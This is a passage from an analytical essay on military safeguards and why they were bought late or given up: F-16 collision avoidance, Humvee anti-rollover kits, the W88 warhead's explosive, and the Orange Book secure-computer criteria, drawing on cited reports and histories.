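Published figures for the F-16 cover different periods, and some are forecasts. The latest count comes from the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, quoted in *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) on the Russian-language Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il.

| Period | Aircraft | People | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 to 2010 | 87 lost | 69 killed | Mayer |
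| 1992 to 2004 | 34 accidents | 24 killed | Fabara |
| Remaining service life, as projected in 2012 | 14 saved | 10 saved | Fabara |
| September 2014 to July 2020 | 10 saved | 11 saved | Air Force Research Laboratory |
| September 2014 to December 2026 | At least 12 saved | At least 13 saved | NEWSru.co.il |

The two sets of losses are consistent, at about 2.8 aircraft a year over the longer period and 2.6 accidents a year over the shorter one. The system has saved about one aircraft a year since 2014, fewer than the F-16 fleet used to lose, but only the newer aircraft have the software and the Air Force needed time to install it. Rescues have slowed from ten aircraft in the first six years to two in the next six, though with numbers this small that could be chance.

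The count of pilots saved is probably a little high. Some pilots eject in time, so between 1992 and 2004 seven people died for every ten accidents. At that rate, 12 crashes would have killed eight or nine people instead of 13. But pilots who need a last-moment automatic recovery are often unconscious or unaware of the danger, so they are less likely than most to eject. Either way, the system has already saved roughly as many lives as was forecast in 2012, well before the end of the F-16's service.

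Weber attributes 26 per cent of F-16 losses to ground collisions, while an earlier article from the same laboratory attributes roughly half to them. The lower figure fits better with the laboratory's calculation that mid-air collisions cause 24 per cent of losses, which Air & Space Forces Magazine described as almost as many as ground collisions cause. On those figures, ground and mid-air collisions together cause half of all losses.

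### Aircraft that still lack it

The F-35 got the system in 2019, about five years ahead of the plan that Air & Space Forces Magazine had reported in 2016. It will eventually protect more than 3,200 F-35s, according to Weber. The US services plan to buy fewer than that, so the figure includes aircraft for other countries, which will receive the system as part of a common product.

F-16 operators have to buy the collision avoidance system for aircraft they already own. Israel has ordered it for its F-16s under a contract worth tens of millions of dollars, NEWSru.co.il reported on 2 December 2026. That was 12 years after the US Air Force began using it.

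The US Navy took equally long. In September 2026 it was preparing to install the collision avoidance system on its F/A-18 Super Hornets and on their electronic warfare version, the EA-18 Growler, according to Aviation Week. The Defense Safety Oversight Council could bring the services together, but each still decided what to put on its own aircraft.

For the older aircraft, the reasons are partly technical. F-16s built before Block 40, which mostly served in the Air National Guard and the Air Force Reserve, needed new processor cards in their analogue flight computers before they could run the software. The laboratory was testing the cards in 2016 but had no date for putting them into service. The programme also left out the older F-15s, whose controls depend less on computers. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system*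 (May 2026) described the F-16 system as still being expanded and upgraded.

The F-22's programme office kept the system's automatic recovery but replaced its terrain scan with a preset altitude. That may be enough for an aircraft that fights mainly at high altitude, though it gives less protection over mountains. The laboratory could recommend the full version, but the programme office made the decision. Transport aircraft need a different manoeuvre, because a heavily loaded one may have to turn away from a mountain it cannot climb over. By 2016 the laboratory had done only basic research on this.

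A successor that also prevents mid-air collisions has stalled at a similar point. The Automatic Integrated Collision Avoidance System (Auto ICAS) lets aircraft exchange positions and agree on how to avoid each other, and it checks that the escape route does not lead into the ground. The laboratory tested it successfully in 2017 with a data link suitable only for trials. Operational use requires a fast, encrypted link. In an article published after the National Commission on Military Aviation Safety's December 2020 report, the laboratory named the lack of such a link as the only gap preventing the system's transition into service.

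The same article describes the system as ready for transition and also calls for more development, laboratory demonstrations and flight tests. The two statements are consistent if the first refers to the software and the second to everything needed to use it on a fleet. A buyer has to pay for both. The Secretary of Defense's office projected that the system would save 18 aircraft, eight pilots and $2.2 billion by 2040 on the F-16 and F-35 alone, so the value of the aircraft saved was at least as strong an argument for this system as it had been for Auto GCAS.

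### What the commission recommended

Congress created the National Commission on Military Aviation Safety to find out why military aircraft were crashing outside combat. Its final report, *Report to the President and the Congress of the United States* (2020), counted 224 deaths, 186 destroyed aircraft and $11.6 billion in losses between fiscal years 2013 and 2020. Collision avoidance is a small part of the report, which mostly concerns other problems, such as too few flying hours, worn-out maintenance crews and irregular funding.

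The commission recommended a Joint Safety Council, led by the services' safety officials and reporting to the Deputy Secretary of Defense. It would set safety standards, analyse accident data and choose priorities. In 1997 the Defense Science Board had wanted a fund for buying equipment, but the commission's proposal did not give the council one.

The commission also wanted to change what the services ask for when they buy aircraft. Pentagon requirements include a few "key performance parameters", which a design must meet or face a formal review. One covers protecting the people on board. The commission proposed broadening it to include preventing accidents, with ground and mid-air collision avoidance as examples, and cited the F-16's record as evidence that the technology worked. Richard Healing, its vice chairman, told Defense Daily that this parameter had traditionally come last in the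 acquisition process, and that a stronger version would force purchasing officials to act.

Such a rule would have put the safeguard into the design of a new aircraft from the start, so its supporters would not have had to persuade each programme office years later. But key performance parameters were part of the joint requirements system, which the Secretary of Defense ordered closed in 2025. Unless the replacement system has a similar rule, supporters of the next safeguard will have to persuade the new portfolio executives one at a time.

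## What the specification leaves out: Humvee brakes and nuclear warheads

Until 2018 the US Army bought Humvees without electronic stability control, which civilian law had required on new American cars and light trucks since 2011. Federal safety standards exempt any vehicle that a manufacturer builds for the armed forces and sells directly to them under a contract specification. If the Army leaves a safeguard out of that specification, no civilian standard requires the manufacturer to include it.

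Designers can also drop a safeguard that is in the policy for a new product, if the wording lets them give it up for more range or payload. In 1983 the US government chose a more easily detonated explosive for the W88, a nuclear warhead for submarine missiles, even though its policy favoured the safer one available.

### Why armour made the Humvee roll over

When the Army specified the Humvee around 1980, no carmaker sold stability control, so leaving it out was not a mistake. The trouble began when the Army added armour during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan to protect crews from roadside bombs. The Army eventually acted on stability after years of dangerous rollovers, particularly of armoured vehicles (Sterenfeld, 2021, *House panel wants faster adoption of humvee anti-rollover tech*).

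A vehicle on a flat road starts to tip in a turn when its sideways acceleration, measured in multiples of gravity (g), exceeds

t ÷ (2 × h)

where t is the distance between the left and right wheels and h is the height of the centre of gravity. Take a truck with wheels 1.8 metres apart, and suppose that armour and a roof turret raise its centre of gravity from 0.8 metres to 1 metre. (These are round numbers, not measurements of a Humvee.) The tipping point falls from about 1.1 g to 0.9 g. Tyres on dry tarmac grip up to roughly 0.8 g, so the unarmoured truck would slide well before it tipped, while the armoured one has almost no margin. A kerb, soft ground or the lean of the body on its springs can use up what is left. The extra weight also gives the brakes more energy to absorb, and a driver who brakes hard enough to lock the front wheels can no longer steer.

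The kit the Army eventually bought combines anti-lock brakes, stability control, traction control and active rollover protection with better brake parts, according to Army Technology. Anti-lock brakes release and reapply the pressure many times a second when a wheel is about to lock, so the driver can still steer. Stability control brakes individual wheels to correct the vehicle's course when it isn't turning the way the driver is steering. The kit doesn't lower the Humvee's centre of gravity, and it can't help when the edge of a road collapses under the vehicle.

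### From ten vehicles to a production order

Ricardo Defense, a Detroit-area engineering firm, developed the system with public help. LIFT, a manufacturing institute supported by the Defense Department, took it on as one of its first projects, according to DBusiness' *Ricardo Defense Signs $89M Vehicle Safety Systems Contract with U.S. Army*. Ricardo then fitted ten Michigan National Guard Humvees with it in a pilot with LIFT, the Office of Naval Research and two Army vehicle organisations. DSIAC's *Humvees Retrofitted With New Safety Upgrades* (2018) lists these partners but not each one's share of the cost. It quotes Thom Green, a Ricardo vice president, saying in March 2018 that the system was tested and "ready to go."

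Green had a product to sell, but the Army's actions support him. That same year it required the system on every new or rebuilt Humvee, and deliveries began in July. Collision avoidance for the F-16 went years without a buyer after its successful demonstration. The Humvee system was much easier to qualify because carmakers had been refining the same technology for two decades and the Army was still buying vehicles to put it in.

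But the order came late in the Humvee's production life. The Army had already reached its purchasing target in February 2011, according to the Army news article *Army hits milestone* (Tricomo, 2024). Most of the fleet would therefore need a retrofit.

### Retrofitting the rest

In 2019 the Army added a retrofit kit to its supply catalogue, so units could in principle get one. It did not sign a contract to buy the kits in quantity until March 2021. Army Recognition's *Ricardo Defense to deliver ABS/ESC retrofit kits for US Army Humvees* (2021) reports a maximum of 9,480 kits over three years, with a first order of 1,200 for $10 million. The contract was worth up to $89.8 million, and Ricardo was the only bidder.

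Within months, a House subcommittee's draft of the defence bill described the Army's investment as "not as aggressive as necessary to manage risk" and called for a briefing, Sterenfeld reported. Congress then provided money for retrofits in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. In August 2023 the Army added $385.6 million to the contract, according to Thropp (2023). That raised the limit to more than 53,000 kits and let the other services order them.

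The delivery figures show the effect on the pace of work. Ricardo had supplied just over 11,000 systems of both kinds by September 2022, according to Defense Advancement's *Additional ABS-ESC Retrofit Kits for US Army* (2022). More than 7,000 went into new or rebuilt vehicles, leaving about 4,000 retrofit kits in the first 18 months. In the next 15 months the number of retrofits rose to 10,000. The Army official in charge told Tricomo that the work could go faster whenever more money became available, which suggests the budget had been slowing it.

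| | New and rebuilt vehicles | Retrofit |
|---|---|---|
| Work began | July 2018 | March 2021 |
| Vehicles equipped | More than 5,000 by March 2021 | 10,000 by December 2023 |
| Average per year | About 1,900 | About 3,600 |
| Years to equip 50,000 at that rate | 27 | 14 |
| Sources | Army Recognition | Army Recognition; Tricomo |

Within months of the order, every new Humvee was built with the system. Retrofitting started almost three years later but then moved nearly twice as fast, because it did not depend on how many Humvees the Army was buying. Congress had to fund the retrofits each year.

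The Army can buy less than a contract's limit allows. In June 2025 it ordered 3,225 more kits for up to $30.6 million, according to the contract database HigherGov. The order went to Detroit Defense, which now supplies the kits. The Army's budget request for fiscal year 2026 still included Humvee kits, in a $98.7 million budget line for upgrades to several kinds of vehicle. That line had received $152.8 million the year before, according to HigherGov's *Modification Of In Svc Equip*.

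The share of the fleet with the system in 2026 has to be estimated. The 10,000 retrofits and 7,000 new and rebuilt vehicles total 17,000, and the 2025 order would bring that to about 20,000, or 40 per cent of the roughly 50,000 armoured Humvees that the Army expected in 2021 to keep. The true number of equipped vehicles is probably higher, since this count leaves out vehicles built after mid-2022 and any other retrofit orders, but some equipped Humvees may be unarmoured or belong to other services. In the U.S. Army's *Red River takes on HMMVW brake system*, an official at the Texas depot that installs the kits spoke of equipping the entire fleet over time. That is a much larger job, because the Army National Guard alone has more than 43,000 Humvees, according to NGAUS (2026), the Guard's lobbying association.

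The Army had planned to replace part of the Humvee fleet with the Joint Light Tactical Vehicle (JLTV), a heavier armoured truck. It has since cut those purchases short, and its request for fiscal year 2027 includes none, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Most soldiers who drive a light vehicle will therefore drive a Humvee for many more years.

### Was the safeguard worth buying?

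After a series of fatal rollovers, bereaved families pressed Congress to act, and Congress asked GAO to investigate, according to Army Times' *Sweeping probe faults Army, Marine training standards* (2021). GAO's *Military Vehicles* (2021) counted 3,753 non-combat accidents in Army and Marine Corps tactical vehicles, from tanks to trucks, between fiscal years 2010 and 2019. The accidents killed 123 service members. Rollovers made up almost a quarter of the accidents but 63 per cent of those that killed a service member.

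GAO attributed most accidents to human causes. It read the Army's investigations of 51 of the worst accidents and found poor supervision or leadership in 76 per cent and inexperience or lack of training in 73 per cent. Equipment, design or mechanical failure appeared in 33 per cent. GAO made nine recommendations, which covered training, supervision, safety staffing and hazards on training ranges. It did not recommend new equipment for the vehicles. GAO reports that the services had carried out six of the nine by 2026.

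Stability control corrects drivers' mistakes and helps inexperienced drivers the most, so these findings don't show that the Army needed better drivers more than better brakes. They do show limits to what the kit can achieve. Soldiers in one brigade told GAO that the seat belts in their Humvees and medium trucks were broken and nobody had replaced them. A working belt is far cheaper than a brake kit, and it protects people in the rollovers that the kit fails to prevent.

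Humvees had more accidents than any other type of vehicle, mainly because there are so many of them. Eight-wheeled Strykers and mine-resistant trucks had higher accident rates per vehicle. Rollovers of all types fell from 131 in 2010 to 64 in 2019, before the retrofits began. Part of that decline probably came from the troop withdrawals from Iraq and Afghanistan.

The contract figures imply a price of about $9,000 per kit before installation, or $450 million for 50,000 vehicles. Ricardo's announcement cited federal road safety data showing that anti-lock brakes and stability control together cut fatal rollovers by 74 per cent. An armoured truck on rough ground may benefit less, so suppose the kit prevents half. If rollovers accounted for the same share of deaths as of fatal accidents, they killed about 77 service members in the ten years GAO studied. If half of those deaths were in Humvees,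 the kit would save about 19 lives a decade. At $10 million per life, the kits would take about 24 years to pay for themselves, though injuries avoided and vehicles saved would shorten that.

By this rough calculation, as in the earlier truck example, whether the system is worth buying depends on how long a vehicle has left. A new Humvee has an expected economic life of 30 years, so the system is probably a good purchase at the factory. The Guard's Humvees are 25 years old on average, so a typical one has five years left on paper, and a kit for it would be hard to justify on these numbers. In practice the Army keeps many vehicles well past 30 years, and in 2021 it expected to have Humvees until 2050. The slow retrofit of the oldest vehicles is therefore easier to defend than the Army's decision to keep buying new ones without the system until 2018.

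### The W88 warhead

In a nuclear warhead, a shell of ordinary explosive surrounds a plutonium core and compresses it to start the nuclear reaction. A fire or crash that sets off the shell can scatter plutonium without causing a nuclear explosion. The physicist Sidney Drell led a panel that examined this danger for the House Armed Services Committee. Its report, *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), estimated that one such accident could contaminate roughly 100 square kilometres and cost at least half a billion dollars to clean up.

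Insensitive high explosive makes this kind of accident much less likely. Conventional explosive can detonate on impact at about 100 miles per hour, while the insensitive type withstands impacts up to about 1,200. But the insensitive type has only two-thirds the energy per pound, so a warhead needs more of it and becomes heavier and bulkier.

The safer explosive had strong official support. In 1978 the Senate Armed Services Committee recommended it for all future nuclear weapons. In 1983 the Defense and Energy Departments, which share responsibility for warheads, agreed to use it in new weapons unless design and operational requirements made the smaller size of the conventional explosive necessary. A 1984 Pentagon directive called for "maximum safety consistent with operational requirements." When a military requirement conflicts with the safeguard, wording like this gives the requirement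 priority.

The W88 used the exception. Each of the Navy's new Trident II missiles was to carry eight of the warheads, and the Navy wanted the longest possible range with a full load. The safer explosive would have meant accepting one of the following:

- slightly less explosive power in each warhead
- perhaps 10 per cent less range
- seven warheads per missile instead of eight

The officials who made the decision also judged the safety benefit minor "to the point of insignificance", because the Navy handles its missiles in isolated places and then keeps them at sea.

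The panel doubted that the benefit was so small. To fit the missile into a submarine, its designers had placed the warheads in a ring around the third-stage rocket motor, whose propellant could detonate. If someone dropped a missile during loading, the motor might explode and drive fragments into the sides of the warheads. The government's safety standard allowed at most a one-in-a-million chance of a significant nuclear yield if a warhead's explosive went off at any one point, but fragments could strike at several points at once. The panel could not say how likely that was and thought nobody had enough data to do so. New three-dimensional computer models had also shown that the risk of accidental detonation was greater for some warheads than designers had believed, though the public part of the report does not identify them.

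A propellant that does not detonate would have shortened the missile's range by less than 4 per cent. The Navy could also have reduced the danger without changing the missile, by attaching the warheads after the missile was in its launch tube. Its standard procedure was to load the two together.

The panel thought the military case had weakened too. The Cold War was ending, and the panel expected arms talks to reduce the number of warheads on each missile. With fewer warheads, a missile with all the safer components could have flown even further than the existing one. There was also time to reconsider, because production of the W88 had stopped when the factory that made its plutonium cores shut down. The panel asked the government to compare the risk of keeping the warhead with the cost and delay of changing it, but did not demand a redesign.

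The Navy kept the W88 with its conventional explosive. Any redesign became much harder after 1992, when the United States stopped the underground nuclear tests that designers would have used to check it. In *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, written in the mid-1990s, the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament group, considered the panel's concerns mostly resolved. It argued that the simplest ways to reduce the remaining risk were to change how the military handled its weapons and to retire more of them. A disarmament group would naturally prefer these steps to a new warhead, but the panel's point about loading supports its argument.

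At least one nuclear safeguard, like the Humvee kit, had to wait for retrofit money even though it took little away from the product's performance. In 1972, engineers at Sandia National Laboratories developed a better electrical safety system, which keeps a fire or crash from arming a warhead. The panel described it as relatively simple and inexpensive. It entered service in 1977, but at the start of 1990 only 52 per cent of the stockpile had it. The panel noted that the programme for upgrading old weapons had a limited budget and that building new ones took priority.

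### When giving up a safeguard is reasonable

Missiles with a shorter range would have left Trident submarines less ocean to hide in while staying within reach of their targets, a serious drawback for a weapon meant to survive a first strike. A planner in 1983 could reasonably have accepted a small risk of a loading accident to keep the longer range. The panel accepted such trade-offs in principle, and said there was no clear answer to the question "How safe is safe enough?" But it objected to making them without good data, and wanted the burden of proof to fall on those who claimed a weapon was safe.

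The panel also wanted to change who made the judgement. The service that would use a weapon chaired the two groups that reviewed the weapon's safety, and most of the groups' members usually reported to that service. The panel saw a conflict with those members' career interests. It proposed that the Energy Department's representative chair the top nuclear weapons council whenever it discussed safety. A service is less likely to use an exception for operational requirements routinely if someone outside the service has to agree that it applies.

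The Army also made a trade when it armoured its Humvees, and probably a good one, since bombs were killing soldiers and the armour stopped many of the fragments. But it could have added armour without giving up stability control, by requiring armoured Humvees to pass the same turning test, at the same speed, as unarmoured ones. Engineers would then have had to restore the lost stability, perhaps with a wider axle, a lower turret or electronic control. That requirement would also have covered later, unforeseen changes to the vehicle.

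The 2018 order, by contrast, applied to only one type of vehicle. The Army's budget request for fiscal year 2026 also included money to add electronic stability control to early models of the JLTV, the truck the Army bought to replace part of the Humvee fleet.

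## Secure computers that the government asked for and did not buy

In August 1983 the US Department of Defense published detailed criteria for secure computer systems. Computer makers had discussed the ideas with the government for years, and many planned products to meet the criteria. Yet Lipner's 2015 history, *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, counts only two general-purpose operating systems that had reached the criteria's upper grades by 1990. The Army bought Humvees without stability control because the specification left it out, whereas secure computers had a specification that few purchasing offices held suppliers to.

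### Secrets on a shared machine

Defence agencies used to protect classified data by locking the computer in a vault and running jobs there in batches. In the late 1960s they began moving to machines that served many people at once through terminals. The Air Force's Military Airlift Command carried mostly unclassified cargo and passengers but occasionally had to keep a mission secret. By 1970 it wanted to process data on those missions on mainframes that people without clearances also used. The Air Force Data Service Center, in the Pentagon, had a less demanding need. It wanted programmers with Secret clearances to write models that analysts would apply to Top Secret data on the same machine.

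A Defense Science Board task force studied the problem from 1967 to 1969. It concluded that the technology of the time could not protect classified data on a machine open to people without clearances.

The Air Force set out to develop a safeguard called mandatory access control. On an ordinary computer, the owner of a file decides who else may open it. Under mandatory control, each file carries a label such as Secret, each user has a clearance, and the operating system enforces two rules that users cannot waive:

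- A program may read a file only if the user's clearance is at least as high as the file's label.
- A program may write to a file only if the file's label is at least as high as the level at which the program is running.

The rule on writing protects against programs with hidden instructions. Suppose an analyst with a Top Secret clearance runs a borrowed program that secretly copies data. The program can read Top Secret files because the analyst can, but it can't copy their contents into a file that a colleague with only a Secret clearance could open. In 1973 Bell and LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation, a federally funded research centre, set out rules of this kind in a mathematical model that shaped the field for the next 15 years.

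### Research money without a purchaser

In 1972 a panel of experts advised the Air Force on how to build such a system. It estimated that doing without one cost $100 million a year. It also proposed a design principle, the reference monitor, which is a part of the system that checks every attempt to reach data. The monitor must be protected from tampering by other programs and small enough for engineers to analyse completely. The panel assumed that once the research was finished, the government would ask for bids and capable suppliers would respond. Lipner finds it surprising that the panel did not discuss the commercial computer industry, which sold to a broad market and treated the government as one customer among many.

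Roger Schell, the Air Force officer who had commissioned the panel, then put together a project to rebuild Multics around a reference monitor. Multics was an operating system that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had helped create and Honeywell sold. Some senior Air Force officials believed that industry would solve any problem worth solving, and headquarters never fully funded the work. The project collapsed in 1976, early in the design phase. According to Schell, Pentagon research officials had tried to cut his budget every year, at first objecting that nobody could build such a system and eventually that it would be useless even if somebody did.

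The Data Service Center did buy a Multics system from Honeywell, under a contract that required the company to add mandatory access control. This version lacked the reference monitor that Schell wanted, but it had a paying customer with a particular use for it. Multics later became one of the two operating systems to reach the upper grades.

By the late 1970s ARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, was paying for all or part of at least four secure operating systems. Most of the teams meant to produce usable systems, but they were research contractors. The only team at a computer maker worked in Honeywell's government contracting division, separate from its commercial products.

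Steve Walker, who had run ARPA's security research, moved to the Office of the Secretary of Defense in 1978 and helped to change the strategy so that the government would publish criteria, computer makers would meet them in their ordinary products, and a new centre would grade the results. Walker wanted to put the centre in a civilian agency. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects US government communications and intercepts foreign ones, insisted on having it and got it in 1981. Schell, who became the centre's deputy director, recalled that the military services had agreed on nothing about its location except that it should not be NSA. The agency kept its own computers isolated and had no urgent need for machines that handled data at different levels of secrecy together, so the services feared it would set a standard that nobody could meet.

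### What each grade required

The centre's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* soon became known as the Orange Book, after the colour of its cover. The edition that the Department of Defense (1985) issued as a formal standard has seven classes, from D, for systems that fail to qualify for a higher class, to A1.

| Class | What it added to the class below |
|---|---|
| C1 | Separates users from each other's data, for people who cooperate and work at the same level of secrecy |
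| C2 | Makes each person accountable through logins and a record of security-related events |
| B1 | Labels data and enforces mandatory access control |
| B2 | Rests on a formal model of the security rules, and includes a search for hidden ways to leak data |
| B3 | Contains a reference monitor small enough for engineers to test and analyse |
| A1 | Adds no new functions, but far more evidence that the design is correct |

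The hidden leaks in class B2 are called covert channels. A Top Secret program that cannot write to a Secret file might still fill and empty part of the disk in a pattern. A Secret program could watch the free space change and read the pattern as a message, one binary digit at a time. Removing every covert channel from a shared machine proved impractical, so the criteria required developers to find the channels and estimate how much data each could carry.

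Almost all of Class A1's requirements concerned assurance. Developers had to start with a mathematical model of the security rules. They then wrote a formal specification of the system's design and showed, partly by proof, that it was consistent with the model. They did not have to prove that the program code matched the specification, a proof that early drafts had reserved for a still higher class. They also had to control every change to the hardware and software throughout the product's life and protect copies from tampering during delivery. A government team of at least three people then tested the product for three to six months and made at least 25 attempts of its own design to get past the security.

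The centre expected the makers to get their existing products rated C2, then add mandatory controls for B1, and meanwhile build new systems for B2 and above. Its staff called B1 "training wheels" because they thought the interesting work was at the higher ratings.

The standard didn't require anyone to buy the systems built to meet it. Defence bodies had to use its criteria when they evaluated a system's security, but using them in purchase requirements was optional. Even after a product was rated, officials had to approve each installation for its particular users, data and physical protection, so a buyer of an A1 system had to pay for further qualification work.

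### What had passed by 1990

The centre completed 20 evaluations between 1984 and 1990, most of them at C2. The figures below count evaluations, and some products were evaluated more than once.

| Class | 1984 to 1990 | 1991 to 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | 1 | 0 |
| C2 | 12 | 20 |
| B1 | 4 | 24 |
| B2 | 2 | 4 |
| B3 | 0 | 5 |
| A1 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 20 | 56 |

The two general-purpose operating systems rated above B1 were Multics, at B2, and Honeywell's SCOMP, at A1. SCOMP had begun as part of Schell's cancelled project and continued with ARPA funding. A secure local network received the other B2 rating.

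Honeywell sold fewer than 30 copies of the original SCOMP and never recovered its costs. When the company planned a version for newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5 per cent over B3. Honeywell dropped the formal proofs and aimed for B3. The formal work for A1 added about 58 per cent to the development cost of the security-critical software in another product, the Standard Mail Guard, which was developed under a government contract. The two figures come from different products, but they suggest why a firm spending its own money would stop at B3.

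In the mid-1980s, IBM built a B2 version of Xenix, an operating system for personal computers. IBM decided that it wasn't worth continuing to sell and gave it to Trusted Information Systems, a consulting company that Walker had founded. Trusted Information Systems later got it through two B2 evaluations.

### Digital's security kernel

Digital Equipment Corporation, then one of the largest American computer makers, nearly finished an A1 system for its VAX computers. The system was a virtual machine monitor, which divides one computer into several simulated ones. Each simulated computer could run its own operating system at its own level of secrecy, while a small core of trusted software, the security kernel, kept them apart.

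Digital conceived the project in 1981 and had a research prototype running by 1984, but full testing at outside sites did not begin until late 1989. By then the kernel had grown to almost 50,000 executable statements, much larger and more complex than the core the 1972 panel had in mind. The formal specification, which Digital never completed, would have run to more than 12,000 lines. The outside tests went well, and the engineers were confident the kernel could earn an A1 rating.

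Digital cancelled its secure VAX system in 1990. The VAX model the engineers had designed it for was near the end of its life, slower and more expensive for its power than newer ones. To save time, they had left out support for Ethernet, the standard way to connect office computers, and potential customers complained. Many customers had also moved from shared computers to individual workstations, where separating users on one machine mattered less. Digital had plans to fix these problems but did not expect sales to repay the cost, partly because US export controls would probably have blocked many sales, even to close NATO allies.

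Lipner was the manager responsible for cancelling the product, which gave him an obvious reason to say that nobody would have bought it. Some of his colleagues thought there were enough potential customers. He also had other stakes in the subject, having worked on the early Air Force projects at MITRE and reviewed the Orange Book before its release. He later ran Microsoft's programme for building security into its development process, which leaves much less of the work to government examiners. But IBM and Honeywell reached similar conclusions about their own products independently of him.

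### "C2 by '92"

In 1987 a government committee on information security issued a policy requiring agencies to use C2 systems for national security information. The centre promoted it with the slogan "C2 by '92". The policy was meant to create the missing demand, though for a much lower grade than the centre had originally wanted.

Lipner thinks the policy worked, and evaluations did rise from about three a year up to 1990 to seven a year afterwards. The breakdown by class suggests the policy had less effect than that. C2 evaluations rose only from 1.7 to 2.5 a year, while most of the increase was at B1, which the policy did not require. Repeated evaluations of successive versions also inflate the B1 figure. The timing fits the policy only loosely, since half of all the evaluations after 1990 took place in 1994 and 1995, after the deadline.

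The number of evaluations is a poor measure of adoption. Most makers put their standard operating systems through C2 evaluation, so a government office could hardly buy a commercial system that had not been through it. Agencies complied with the policy by ordering what they would have ordered anyway, and the makers' other customers got the same logins and audit records. The supplier's condition predicts this outcome for a safeguard that is cheap to add but expensive to maintain as a separate version.

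C2 was cheap for makers to meet, partly because it was close to what they already sold. In 1982 the centre named three existing add-on products for IBM mainframes as likely candidates for the class. C2's features are common today, and Lipner leaves open whether the makers would have introduced them without the government.

### Evaluation that was slow and hard to predict

One of those three candidates, IBM's RACF, received only a C1 rating in 1984, apparently because it did not guarantee that new files would be free of data left over from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought such a guarantee would slow the computer too much, although a competing product provided it and received a C2 rating.

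That requirement was written in the criteria, but others emerged during the evaluations. The people who wrote the criteria had worked together for years and shared a vocabulary. The teams who applied them often had not been part of that group, and they disagreed with suppliers about what words such as "object" covered. Suppliers also could not plan a product around a definition like the one posted on the evaluators' online forum in March 1988, which described "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security."

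The teams also began to demand detailed design documents for C2 and B1 products, though the criteria required very little design documentation at those levels. Makers hired people to write documents that satisfied the evaluators but that no engineer used. Blacker, a set of devices for securing the Defense Data Network, earned A1, the highest rating, in 1991 after five years of evaluation. A commercial product that took that long would be out of date when it reached the market, and customers would have good reason to choose an ordinary one.

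Slow evaluation does not explain the difference between the grades. Disputes over wording and documents arose at C2 and B1 as well, and the makers put up with them there because they expected to sell the result. Evaluation also did not cause most of the eight-year delay at Digital between the first idea and full outside testing. Faster evaluation would have lowered the cost of a high rating and made products less dated on release, and it might have brought in a few more buyers, but it would not have given a purchasing office a reason to insist on B2.

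### A safeguard that got in the way

Mandatory access control caused trouble for its users from the start. One of its first versions ran on ADEPT-50, an experimental system that ARPA funded in the late 1960s. Marvin Schaefer, who worked on it and later became one of the Orange Book's main contributors, often flew from California to the Pentagon to help the users. His paper *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* describes how the system automatically gave each new file the highest classification of any file the user had opened during the session, and only people with access to all of those files could open the new one.

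Suppose Anna opens a Secret file that she shares with Ben and Carla, and then a Top Secret file that she shares with David. If she then writes a memo about lunch, the system classifies it as Top Secret. Ben and Carla cannot open it because they lack access to the Top Secret file, and David cannot because he lacks access to the Secret one. In practice, the list of permitted readers often shrank to one person, and sometimes users could not reopen a file they had closed.

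People with an urgent need will put up with a clumsy safeguard for some time, as some did with ADEPT-50. An Air Force review in 1969 judged the system's risks and limitations too great and advised the service to look elsewhere, but according to Schaefer, the Pentagon and part of the intelligence community used it until well into the 1970s.

The Naval Research Laboratory found similar problems in its Military Message Experiment, which tested electronic mail on a system that followed the Bell and LaPadula model. Lipner reports that people found the system almost unusable and difficult to use securely. The rule on writing causes much of the difficulty. Sending an unclassified reply to a Secret message moves information downwards, and the computer cannot determine whether the reply contains anything secret. Designers exempted certain "trusted" programs from the rules to allow such cases. People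 could not do their work without these exemptions, but each one weakened the mathematical argument that the system was secure.

Users who can't work within a control tend to find a way around it. On a shared computer that Schaefer used in the 1960s, the operators gave priority to programs that interacted often with their users. Researchers responded by adding useless output to their programs, and a few altered the operating system while it was running. They only wanted their work done faster and were not trying to steal anything.

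Informal reports suggest that the controls were useful at the Air Force Data Service Center, where the groups and their levels of secrecy were stable. The controls were much harder to apply to electronic mail, which was about to become common and in which people at different levels exchange messages all day. Commercial customers had even less use for them. Banks cared more about stopping people from altering records than from reading them, and they had no system of clearances for the labels to match.

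### Where the participants disagree

Schell and Lipner agree that the expected buyers never came. Schell had taken the creation of the centre as a sign that the government was serious, and he expected defence offices to require particular classes, such as A1 or B2, in their orders. Computer makers expected this too, at least for the lower classes. Some requests for bids implied that strong security was required, but officials later weakened or waived the terms.

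Lipner and Schell disagree over what the government should have bought. Lipner regards mandatory access control and the mathematics behind it as a dead end that used up years of research. In Schell's view, only the top division offered real protection, and the C classes would stop a bored student but not a foreign intelligence service, which could plant a flaw in the operating system and use it years later. He had wanted the government to pay for A1 evaluations, perhaps share the cost at B3, and leave the rest to the makers. By that standard, "C2 by '92" gave agencies an easily obtained safeguard instead of the one they needed. Schell had a commercial interest in this view, since he later went into business with Gemini Computers, which developed high-security systems.

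Later experience does not settle the argument. In the late 1990s independent researchers began to publish flaws in commercial software, and evaluated products turned out to resist attack no better than others. This is strong evidence against the evaluations most products had gone through, but it reveals little about A1, because there were so few A1 products to attack and Schell had never expected the lower classes to stop a skilled attacker.

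The evidence from all these products suggests that lack of demand explains most of what happened at B2 and above. The other two explanations partly account for the low demand, since slow evaluation made the products expensive and old, and the controls were so awkward that many offices were better off without them. A rule requiring every agency to buy B2 systems would have kept Digital and IBM in the market, but it would also have forced the controls on people who had good reason to avoid them. A narrower rule for offices with stable groups and very sensitive data, such as the Data Service Center, would have been easier to justify. But those offices probably could not have bought enough copies to support a supplier, given how few customers SCOMP had.

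The Common Criteria, an international scheme, replaced the Orange Book around the end of the 1990s. It kept the detailed examinations and heavy documentation until its members decided that these brought no benefit. In 2014 the US branch announced that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost, and that it would now test only specific features against narrowly defined requirements. An updated version of SCOMP was still on sale that year, the only one of the high-security systems to have survived.

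## Car safety research that stopped before production

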